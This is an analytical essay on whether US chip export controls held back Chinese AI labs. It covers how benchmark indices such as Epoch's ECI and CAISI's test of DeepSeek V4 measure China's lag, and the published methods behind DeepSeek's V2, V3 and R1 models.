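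The spending was based on the belief that leading models would need ever more chips. One interpretation of this belief is that a model of a given quality requires a huge cluster, which V3 made much less plausible. Another is that whoever has more chips can build a better model at any given level of efficiency, which V3 does not contradict. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, held the second view. In a passage that CSIS quotes, he argued that companies put all their savings from efficiency into training smarter models.

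The four companies announced their larger budgets after DeepSeek's releases, which fits Amodei's view but isn't conclusive, since a company with data centres under construction has other reasons to carry on. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, and OpenAI alone had 400 million weekly users. The spending is therefore weak evidence of what executives thought about Chinese labs, because they could have expected DeepSeek to succeed and still bought the same chips.

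Outside investors had no money in DeepSeek before R1, but Liang was not looking for funds, so this doesn't show that they had judged it unpromising. American investors had backed other Chinese AI companies. A February 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by the commission, found that they had taken part in deals worth at least $40.2 billion in 251 such companies, although other investors supplied an unknown share of that money.

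In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for original work. He did not think China lacked money, but CSIS wrote that DeepSeek was reportedly seeking venture capital by March 2025.

### Whether DeepSeek refuted the controls

After January 2025 many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed, because DeepSeek had trained a model close to the frontier on chips that Nvidia had deliberately slowed down. Some went further and argued that the controls had helped. In the World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, a former Baidu employee argued that scarcity gave Chinese engineers more reason to get the most out of each GPU. He recalled that when the controls began, people had predicted "annihilation" for China's advanced technology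 sector. He said that those who judged China by its access to Nvidia chips had overlooked its engineers, infrastructure and long-term government support.

CSIS rejected the idea that export controls had helped Chinese labs. American labs were working on efficiency too, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed. Chinese labs might have been further ahead with unlimited chips. Because Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, those it did not sell to China went mostly to American customers.

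These are good arguments against the claim that China gained overall. But the controls probably did affect what DeepSeek worked on. CSIS accepts that many of V3's improvements are especially useful on chips with slow links, and takes this as evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested more directly whether better methods can replace chips. They separated methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs, and measured each by how much extra computing power would have given the same gain. In experiments on small models, the methods that help at any scale together matched the gain from using up to 3.5 times as much computing power. The methods suited to large runs made small models worse, but caught up as the models grew. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that limits on hardware can slow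 progress but cannot stop it, and gave V3 as an example.

V3 is an awkward example, though, because it uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of a model's sub-networks work on each token. Sanderson and colleagues classed this design among the methods that need large training runs and estimated that it gave the same benefit as about seven times as much computing power. DeepSeek's methods let it use far fewer chips than Meta, but they would have been much less help to a lab with only a handful of chips.

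The best defence of the controls is that DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were still legal to export to China. V3 is therefore evidence of how well the 2022 rule worked, including the gap Nvidia had found in it, but not of how well the stricter 2023 rule worked. V3 did show that the officials who had expected China to be stuck with the V100 were wrong.

Defenders also say that controls take time to work, because labs can keep using the chips they already have. Tsai, Triolo and Schaefer had all made this argument by June 2024, before DeepSeek released V3. By their forecasts, Chinese labs should still have had enough chips when V3 came out, 14 months after the bureau announced the ban on the H800.

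Liang's complaint that chip bans were his main problem supports defenders of the controls as well. It shows that the controls hurt DeepSeek, though they did not stop it from releasing V3 five months later. CSIS also says Liang blamed the controls for Chinese labs needing two to four times as much computing power, but this is weaker evidence. If CSIS is referring to the July 2024 interview, it misread Liang, as Mok did, because his figure described efficiency.

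A shortage of chips may have affected DeepSeek more when it had to serve customers. After R1 made the company famous, its service often failed and it temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it more likely that the company did not have enough computing power.

Even the stricter rule did not stop chips from reaching China. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Lim (2025), citing the CSIS paper in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, reported that Huawei also used shell companies to obtain more than two million pieces of AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. CSIS still wanted to keep the controls, and expected them to matter most as labs increased their computing power tenfold or a hundredfold. But it thought a lead of more than "a year or two" was unrealistic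 even with extremely aggressive controls. Raimondo had claimed a lead of about that length in 2023 and promised to defend it. By March 2025, some supporters of the controls thought such a lead was the most the controls could achieve.

Later evidence has not settled the dispute. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model on only 512 H800s, so the old chips remained useful for longer than regulators wanted when they wrote the 2023 rule. But a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that the shortage of graphics cards was its most severe problem. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony from December 2025, quotes him and suggests that without the controls China might have built the first cluster of a million chips, which is plausible but impossible to check.

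By 2026 some of the argument had moved away from training. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Transformer that Chinese developers were competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because of the limits they faced. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had earlier proposed a Manhattan Project, published the staff paper *Two Loops* in March 2026. The paper warned that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, so Chinese factories could collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. It said this could give China an advantage even if the controls on training worked.

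## What benchmarks showed about the gap

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Raimondo, Tsai and Schmidt each put the American lead at about two years or more. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring models, can be used to check these estimates, but the scores must first be converted into months.

### From scores to months

A single benchmark is of little use for measuring progress over several years. It can't rank models once most of them answer nearly everything correctly, and a test hard enough for the newest models is too hard for older ones. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 125.76, and o1, from December 2024, scored 142.28.

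To measure the lag, Epoch lists the models that had the highest score in their country when they came out. For each day it takes the best Chinese score so far and looks back to when the best American model was at that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. For individual models, Epoch's scores give these lags:

| Chinese model | Release date | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
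|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 125.54 | GPT-4 (125.76), 14 March 2023 | 14 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.26 | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.33), 15 February 2024 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 136.51 | o1-mini (136.44), 12 September 2024 | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.33 | o1 (142.28), 5 December 2024 | 1.5 months |

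DeepSeek-V2 came out 420 days after GPT-4 and scored 0.22 points less, which counts as a tie. The lags for V3 and R1 are less certain because the top American score rises in jumps. OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, on the same day as o1-preview. The next American step up was o1, which scored almost six points higher than o1-mini, and R1 scored almost exactly halfway between them. Counting from o1 probably understates R1's lag, since R1 did not reach o1's score. Counting from o1-mini, which R1 had clearly passed, gives 4.3 months and probably overstates the lag. Epoch seems to use the second method, since the shortest lag it reports is four months.

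V3 scored slightly higher than o1-mini, so without the one-point allowance it would be matched with o1 instead, and its lag would shrink to three weeks.

A different index gives a similar result for R1. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find the first closed model that matched or exceeded each open one. He put R1 130 days behind, exactly the time between 12 September 2024 and R1's release.

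Epoch gives the December 2024 version of V3 and DeepSeek's March 2025 update a single score, so the later version may have raised it. The score's confidence interval is also wide, from 132.41 to 138.30. At the bottom of that range, V3 would be level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch dates to ten months before V3.

*Are open models catching up*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, ranks V3 lower than Epoch does. It averages four benchmarks, each scaled so that the best result of the period is 100. V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. Since GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, this suggests a lag of a little over seven months. In Epoch's table, however, V3 is eight points ahead of that first version of GPT-4o. V3's lag could therefore have been anything from a few weeks to ten months, depending on the method.

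### The measured lag and the quoted one

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States. People who said China was behind were right, but most well-known estimates of the gap were too large.

On 7 May 2024, the day Epoch says V2 was released, Schmidt told Bloomberg he estimated the gap at two or three years. Epoch puts the gap then at 14 months, the longest it reports, which is ten months less than the low end of his range.

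Tsai's two-year estimate, made that April, was closer. The best Chinese model with an ECI score at the time was 01.AI's Yi-34B, which was about level with GPT-3.5, released 16 months earlier. This lag exceeds Epoch's maximum because Epoch's own comparison starts later. The actual lag may have been shorter, because Epoch has no score for Qwen1.5-72B, which Tsai's company had released in February.

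Lee's September 2024 estimate that Chinese labs were six to nine months behind fits the benchmark results best. Qwen2.5-72B, released that month, was about seven months behind, counting from the February version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. This may overstate the lag, because Epoch gives the February and September versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro a single score. Counting from GPT-4o, the lag was about four months.

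The ECI cannot test the estimated gap of at least two or three years that Toner, Xiao and Ding reported in June 2023, because that would require scores for American models from 2021 or earlier, and Epoch's data start in January 2023. The earliest Chinese model in the comparison, Baichuan's from June 2023, scored below the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models. Epoch leaves it out because it was probably not China's best model at the time.

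The scores also suggest that R1's capability would have surprised even people who had followed Chinese models closely. DeepSeek gained almost 14 points in the eight and a half months between V2 and R1, a gain that had taken American labs between 18 and 21 months. Someone who had measured the lag correctly in May 2024 and assumed that both countries would keep improving at the same speed would have expected a model like R1 in early 2026.

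The American lead then grew again. OpenAI had announced its next reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024, six days before the V3 report, and released it in April 2025. No Chinese model in Epoch's table, which covers releases up to December 2025, had passed o3. Anyone who concluded in January 2025 that China had caught up was therefore also wrong. A lag based on release dates also leaves out models that American labs have built but not yet released.

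### What people could measure at the time

Epoch had not yet calculated these lags in 2024. Analysts had single tests such as MMLU and SuperCLUE, the LMSYS ranking, and tables of developers' self-reported scores. These were enough to cast doubt on a lag of two or three years. For example, V2 had passed GPT-4 on SuperCLUE within 15 months of GPT-4's release. But that test was in Chinese, and most of the MMLU scores came from the developers themselves.

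Broader assessments appeared only after technology shares fell. Stanford University published its annual AI Index in April 2025. Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by double-digit percentages a year earlier but had since nearly matched them on two important benchmarks, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). Stanford concluded that "the race is tighter than ever, and no one has a clear lead".

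The AI Index also counted 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones from 2024. Private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in the United States, nearly 12 times as much as in China. Analysts who judged China by investment or by the number of models, as many had in 2024, would have missed how much its best models had improved.

A month later, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that the lag was shrinking. The American security company based this on benchmarks, the judgement of industry experts and Elo scores, which are ratings borrowed from chess that rise when a model wins a comparison with another. It still thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030, because China did not clearly lead in any area it examined, including funding, talent and computing power.

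These measures differ partly because the AI Index compares scores at the same moment, while a lag is the time between American and Chinese models reaching the same score. Converting one into the other requires knowing how fast the best models are improving. When American labs improve quickly, a Chinese model can be many points behind but only a few months late, whereas a one-point gap can amount to a year's lag if American progress stalls.

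Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The fall from 9% to 6% does not mean that the lag in months shrank by a third.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. People who compare chatbot answers may prefer a pleasant style, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether a model can repair software. Recorded Future's estimate is compatible with Epoch's because the former is for a single date, while Epoch's seven months is an average over a period in which the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

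### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight successor to V3. CAISI (2026) judged V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. If some students sit an easy exam and others a hard one, their raw marks are not comparable. The theory solves this by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as the students and uses the simplest version of the formula:

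p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If θ equals δ, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

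CAISI estimated the lag by plotting the abilities of 35 models against their release dates and drawing one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line is roughly eight months behind. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

By contrast, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's results show that the difference came from particular benchmarks. V4 beat Opus 4.6 by one to five percentage points on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of science problems. But it scored 46% to Opus's 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 44% to 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI had used non-public questions for both. V4 also did worse on a set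 of hacking challenges, scoring 32% to Opus's 46%.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas a developer can pick whichever tests suit its model. This is a good reason to trust CAISI's figure over DeepSeek's.

CAISI's figure can also be criticized, starting with its weighting. CAISI weights five subjects equally, then weights the benchmarks within each subject equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each in the V4 test, so each of those benchmarks counted for a fifth of the result, while each mathematics competition counted for a fifteenth. The three benchmarks on which V4 did worst made up half of the total. The weighting is defensible, but giving mathematics more weight would have produced a shorter lag.

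Testing conditions are another difficulty. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, omits CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores because CAISI ran the models differently from other testers. A commenter there pointed out that CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63%, compared with an official score of about 69%, and GPT-5.5 79%, compared with 85%. CAISI says it averages the results differently. This makes its scores hard to combine with anyone else's, but it is not evidence of bias against DeepSeek, since the American models lost points too. CAISI also capped how much text a model could use on each task, which may lower the scores of models that reason at length.

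Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. To avoid this, CAISI ran V4 on chips it rented itself, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on a public science test.

Politics is another reason for caution, because the Commerce Department also writes the export controls and so has an interest in showing that they work. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST, which houses CAISI, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". The eight-month gap his department later measured is smaller than his description suggests.

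CAISI has also published results more favorable to Chinese labs. In November 2025, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and considered it a sign of growing depth in Chinese AI (CAISI, 2025). It later found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was leading a coding ranking by June 2026, so its lag was about six months, and CAISI's method evidently doesn't always produce an eight-month lag.

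Other testers mostly reported shorter lags for the same period. Epoch AI put the best open models four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the best open models through most of 2025. Eight months is at the high end of the estimates for V4, and DeepSeek's two months is below all of them.

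### Whether the same bias flattered V3 and R1

V4's results on public benchmarks raise the possibility that V3 and R1 were also further behind than they seemed. A developer may fail to remove test questions from its training data or adjust a model until it scores well on popular tests. Either would increase the model's public scores more than its ability.

The best evidence comes from *How far behind are open models*, which draws on nine public benchmarks and eight that are at least partly private. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching a score and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024 and R1 reached them in January 2025, so the measured gap for each was 4.3 months.

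In 2026 the gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so public benchmarks made open models look better than they were. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. R1's strong results on private benchmarks suggest that it was not merely well prepared for public tests. An analysis of Chinese open models alone found nearly the same gap from July 2024 onwards and a notably larger one before that, which fits the 14 months Epoch found for V2.

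Results on private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and questions from ARC-AGI may have leaked to the companies whose models were tested. Both would help closed American models. The analysts also suggested, while calling it speculation, that Chinese models may be further behind in everyday work than any benchmark shows, because big American companies learn from many more business customers. Much of the data from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves, so the comparison is weakest for the years before V3.

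Even after a deliberately harsh correction for test preparation, V3 and R1 were less than two years behind. DeepSeek described R1 as on par with o1, which had been released six and a half weeks earlier. If that claim understated the lag by the same factor as DeepSeek's benchmarks for V4, which implied a lag a quarter as long as CAISI's figure, R1 was about six months behind. For V3, doubling the seven months implied by SemiAnalysis gives about 15 months. Test preparation could have hidden several months of the lag, but not enough to support an estimate of two or three years.

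### The gap in late 2026

Most of the latest figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put 93 days behind the closed frontier. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grew because this kind of measure increases by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

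The gap is larger for hacking ability. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a result from a cybersecurity version of the ECI. The best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Both leading open models are Chinese and the closed models at the frontier are American, so these numbers for the gap between open and closed models are also a fair guide to the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI found that the two gaps are very similar, since nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. They would differ more if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025, or if an American company released the best open model. In July 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier, according to Raschka, while the best Chinese models were much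 further behind.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation. Even nine months would be less than half the lead that Schmidt described in May 2024.

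## What Chinese technical reports had published, and what V3 and R1 added

R1 was hard to predict from V2's benchmark scores, but DeepSeek had also published its methods in a series of English-language papers that began in January 2024. It reused most of those methods in V3 and R1.

### DeepSeekMoE: many small experts

Large language models mostly consist of dozens of similar layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. In an ordinary (dense) model, the whole feed-forward network processes every token. A mixture of experts has several such networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then hold many more parameters without much more computation per token.

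The router scores how well each expert suits the token. If u is the list of numbers that represents the token and sᵢ is its score with expert i, the layer computes

output = u + Σ sᵢ · Eᵢ(u)

Here Eᵢ(u) is the result of running the token through expert i, and the sum covers only the few experts with the highest scores.

Earlier mixture-of-experts models typically had 8 or 16 experts and used one or two per token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) argued that this wasted parameters because, with so few experts, each one has to handle unrelated kinds of text, and several learn the same common knowledge.

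To make the experts more specialised, Dai and colleagues split each one into smaller experts and used proportionally more of them per token, without changing the amount of computation. With 16 experts and two used per token, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with eight used per token, and 4,426,165,368 possible combinations. To reduce duplication, they also added shared experts, which process every token and can hold knowledge that the others would otherwise each have to learn. They credited an early form of shared experts to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and others.

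A 16-billion-parameter model of this kind performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA2 7B with about 40% of the computation. In a preliminary test with 145 billion parameters, the design matched DeepSeek's own dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation. DeepSeek was therefore reporting a reduction in computation of more than two-thirds a year before technology shares fell. Because this comparison was with DeepSeek's own earlier model, it is better evidence about the design than about how DeepSeek compared with American labs.

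The paper also mentioned that DeepSeek had clusters of A100s and H800s. It came out three months after American officials announced the ban on H800 exports. A version appeared in the 2024 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs one of the field's main conferences, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites that version.

### DeepSeekMath: scoring answers against each other

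*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1. The researchers took a small model with 7 billion parameters, trained it further on text that included 120 billion tokens of mathematics from the public web, and then applied reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needs some way to judge whether an answer was better than expected. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how well an answer will do. That model is often as large as the first, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. Shao and colleagues' method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without it. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, each answer earns a reward r, and the advantage A of answer i is

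Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, four of them correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem changes the model more.

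If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

GRPO also keeps the model from changing too fast. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. In the form DeepSeek used for R1, training maximises the group's average of

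min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more likely beyond the upper limit in one update doesn't increase the objective further. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

GRPO mainly saves resources. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a later comparison on mathematics problems, in which PPO did much worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning.

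Reinforcement learning raised the small DeepSeek model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. Two other Chinese models also came close, Baichuan-3 at 49.2% and Zhipu's GLM-4 at 47.9%. However, DeepSeek's model specialized in mathematics, and even there it struggled with problems about triangles and ellipses.

Shao and colleagues tested the model before and after reinforcement learning, giving it many attempts at each question. After the training, its most common answer was correct more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was correct had not improved. They concluded that the model had probably become more reliable at giving answers it could already find, without gaining fundamental ability. Readers who accepted this had a reason not to expect much more from the method.

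### DeepSeek-V2: a smaller memory

V2, from May 2024, had about 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion were active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens, according to *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025), an overview of the company's main papers. V2 combined the small and shared experts with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a new method that saves memory when the model is running.

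A language model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. It has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head needs a key and a value for every earlier token. The key determines how relevant that token is, and the value is the information it contributes. Recomputing these for each new token would be slow, so the model stores them in a cache, which grows with the length of the text and can exceed a chip's memory.

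MLA instead stores a compressed version, c = W·h, where h is the token's representation and W is a matrix that shrinks it to a shorter list of numbers. Two other matrices turn c back into keys and values for all the heads when the model needs them. A separate short key, which the heads share, records the token's position.

V3 uses the same kind of attention, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the dimensions needed to calculate the saving. Each of V3's 61 layers has 128 heads, and a head's key and value would normally have 128 numbers each. The compressed list has 512 numbers, and the position key has 64.

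| V3's cache | Ordinary attention | MLA |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token in each layer | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 512 + 64 = 576 |
| Numbers per token in all 61 layers | 1,998,848 | 35,136 |
| Memory per token, at two bytes per number | 4.0 megabytes | 0.07 megabytes |
| Memory for a text of 128,000 tokens | 512 gigabytes | 9 gigabytes |

With these dimensions, MLA makes the cache 98.2% smaller. Ordinary attention would have needed 13 of the 40-gigabyte A100s in DeepSeek's older cluster just to hold the cache for one text of that length.

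DeepSeek's best-known figure for V2 is a 93.3% reduction in cache size. The figure compares V2 with the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter model, which differed in more than its attention mechanism, so it does not measure the effect of MLA alone. A smaller cache lets the same chips serve more users at once, which helps explain how DeepSeek could charge so little for V2.

### The coding model, the cluster and other Chinese labs

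In January 2024, *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that DeepSeek's open programming models, with up to 33 billion parameters, had beaten GPT-3.5. In June, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) described training a partly trained copy of V2 on another 6 trillion tokens, 60% of them source code. The resulting model scored 75.7% on MATH and 90.2% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 76.6% and 91.0%.

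The model scored 79.2% on MMLU, about seven points below the original GPT-4, so these results did not put DeepSeek only one month behind OpenAI overall. It was the first open model to pass 10% on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, but it still failed most of those tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO. Some coding problems had too few tests to catch every mistake, and they found that a separate reward model trained on test results worked better than rewarding code directly for passing the tests. For R1, DeepSeek used the test results directly.

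*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, August 2024) described High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s. The company had bought a cheaper version of the chip, which plugs into standard server slots, and its engineers wrote their own communication software to make up for the slower connections. On matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, the chips ran at about 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's DGX servers. The whole cluster cost about half as much as one built from DGX servers, partly because it needed 122 network switches instead of 1,320. An and colleagues were already planning a new cluster for training mixture-of-experts models.

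The cluster predates the export controls, which supports CSIS's view that High-Flyer was interested in efficiency before the controls. DeepSeek's engineers already had experience with slow connections when they began working with H800s.

Alibaba and Tencent also published strong open models. In tests by DeepSeek, which had little reason to favor a competitor, the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.0% on MMLU and 54.4% on MATH. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than five times as large, scored 84.4% and 49.0%. Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, another open mixture-of-experts model, in November 2024.

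### What a reader could have inferred by mid-2024

By the end of June 2024, a careful reader of DeepSeek's papers could have known that the company had H800s, a design that cut training computation by more than half, a way to run long texts with little memory, and a method of reinforcement learning that needed little computation. The reader could also have known that DeepSeek's best model was close to GPT-4o in mathematics and short programming tasks. These results were hard to reconcile with a lag of two or three years, even though they covered only part of what a frontier model could do.

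Readers could reasonably have expected a larger model that combined these methods, which is a fair description of V3. The papers gave them much less reason to expect R1. In DeepSeek's later tests, the May version of V2 solved 4.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPT-4o solved 9.3%. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, V2 scored 9.0% and GPT-4o 38.2%. Nobody had yet released a reasoning model like o1, and none of DeepSeek's papers described one. The papers also did not show that the company could train a model much larger than V2, or do so with 8-bit numbers.

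### What V3 added

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It is almost three times the size of V2, but the active share fell from about 9% to 5.5%. Nearly every layer has one shared expert and 256 others, from which a router selects eight for each token.

DeepSeek described MLA and this expert design as "thoroughly validated" in V2. Some later accounts make V3 look more original than it was. Mohanty lists several refinements to MLA, including one that drops old cache entries in deeper layers, but the V3 report's description of its attention method does not include that feature.

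#### Load balancing

Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and some chips idle. Developers usually correct this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use added to the error that training reduces. If the penalty is too strong, it makes the model worse by pushing tokens towards experts that suit them less.

For V3, DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias, b. The router chooses experts for a token by s + b, where s is the affinity score between the token and the expert, but weights their outputs by s alone. After each training step, b falls by a small fixed amount if the expert was overloaded and rises by the same amount if it was underused. The V3 report credits the method to a paper Wang and others published earlier in 2024.

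In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%, though the MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. In other experiments on small models, a penalty worked just as well when DeepSeek applied it to a large batch of text instead of to each passage. The benefit therefore seems to come more from letting experts specialise within a passage than from the bias itself. DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty in V3 to prevent extreme cases.

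#### 8-bit training

DeepSeek's most important engineering advance in V3 was to do most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers. In theory this doubles their speed compared with 16-bit numbers, and it saves memory. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Developers usually rescale a whole table of numbers to fit the available range, so one unusually large number can leave the rest with very little precision.

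DeepSeek separately rescaled each group of 128 values in the data passing through the model and each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the products, which led to errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. It also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

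DeepSeek tested training with 8-bit numbers on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The error in predicting text stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers. Other researchers had already trained models with 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek showed that it worked for an extremely large one.

#### Multi-token prediction and slow links

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after the next one, an idea it adapted from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and others. A small module combines the main model's output with the next token and predicts the one that follows, so the model learns more from each passage. Developers can remove the module after training or use it to generate text faster. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, the model's HumanEval score rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, while its MMLU score fell by about one point.

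The H800's slow links also shaped V3's training. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over many machines, and without changes the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. It therefore sent each token to at most four machines and wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips compute and exchange data at the same time. It still had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

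V3 solved 39.2% of the problems in AIME 2024, compared with 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Some of this performance came from R1, since DeepSeek had used an internal version of R1 to write reasoning examples for V3. V3 was still behind in other areas, such as SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software test, where it fixed 42.0% of the faults and Claude fixed 50.8%.

### What R1 added

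R1 differs from V3 only in the training after pretraining. Developers normally begin that training by showing the model worked examples. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this step and applied GRPO directly to V3's pretrained base. The model earned a reward for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the model's code on tests. It also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself.

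In each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised R1 paper. Its answers grew longer, and words associated with checking work, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common.

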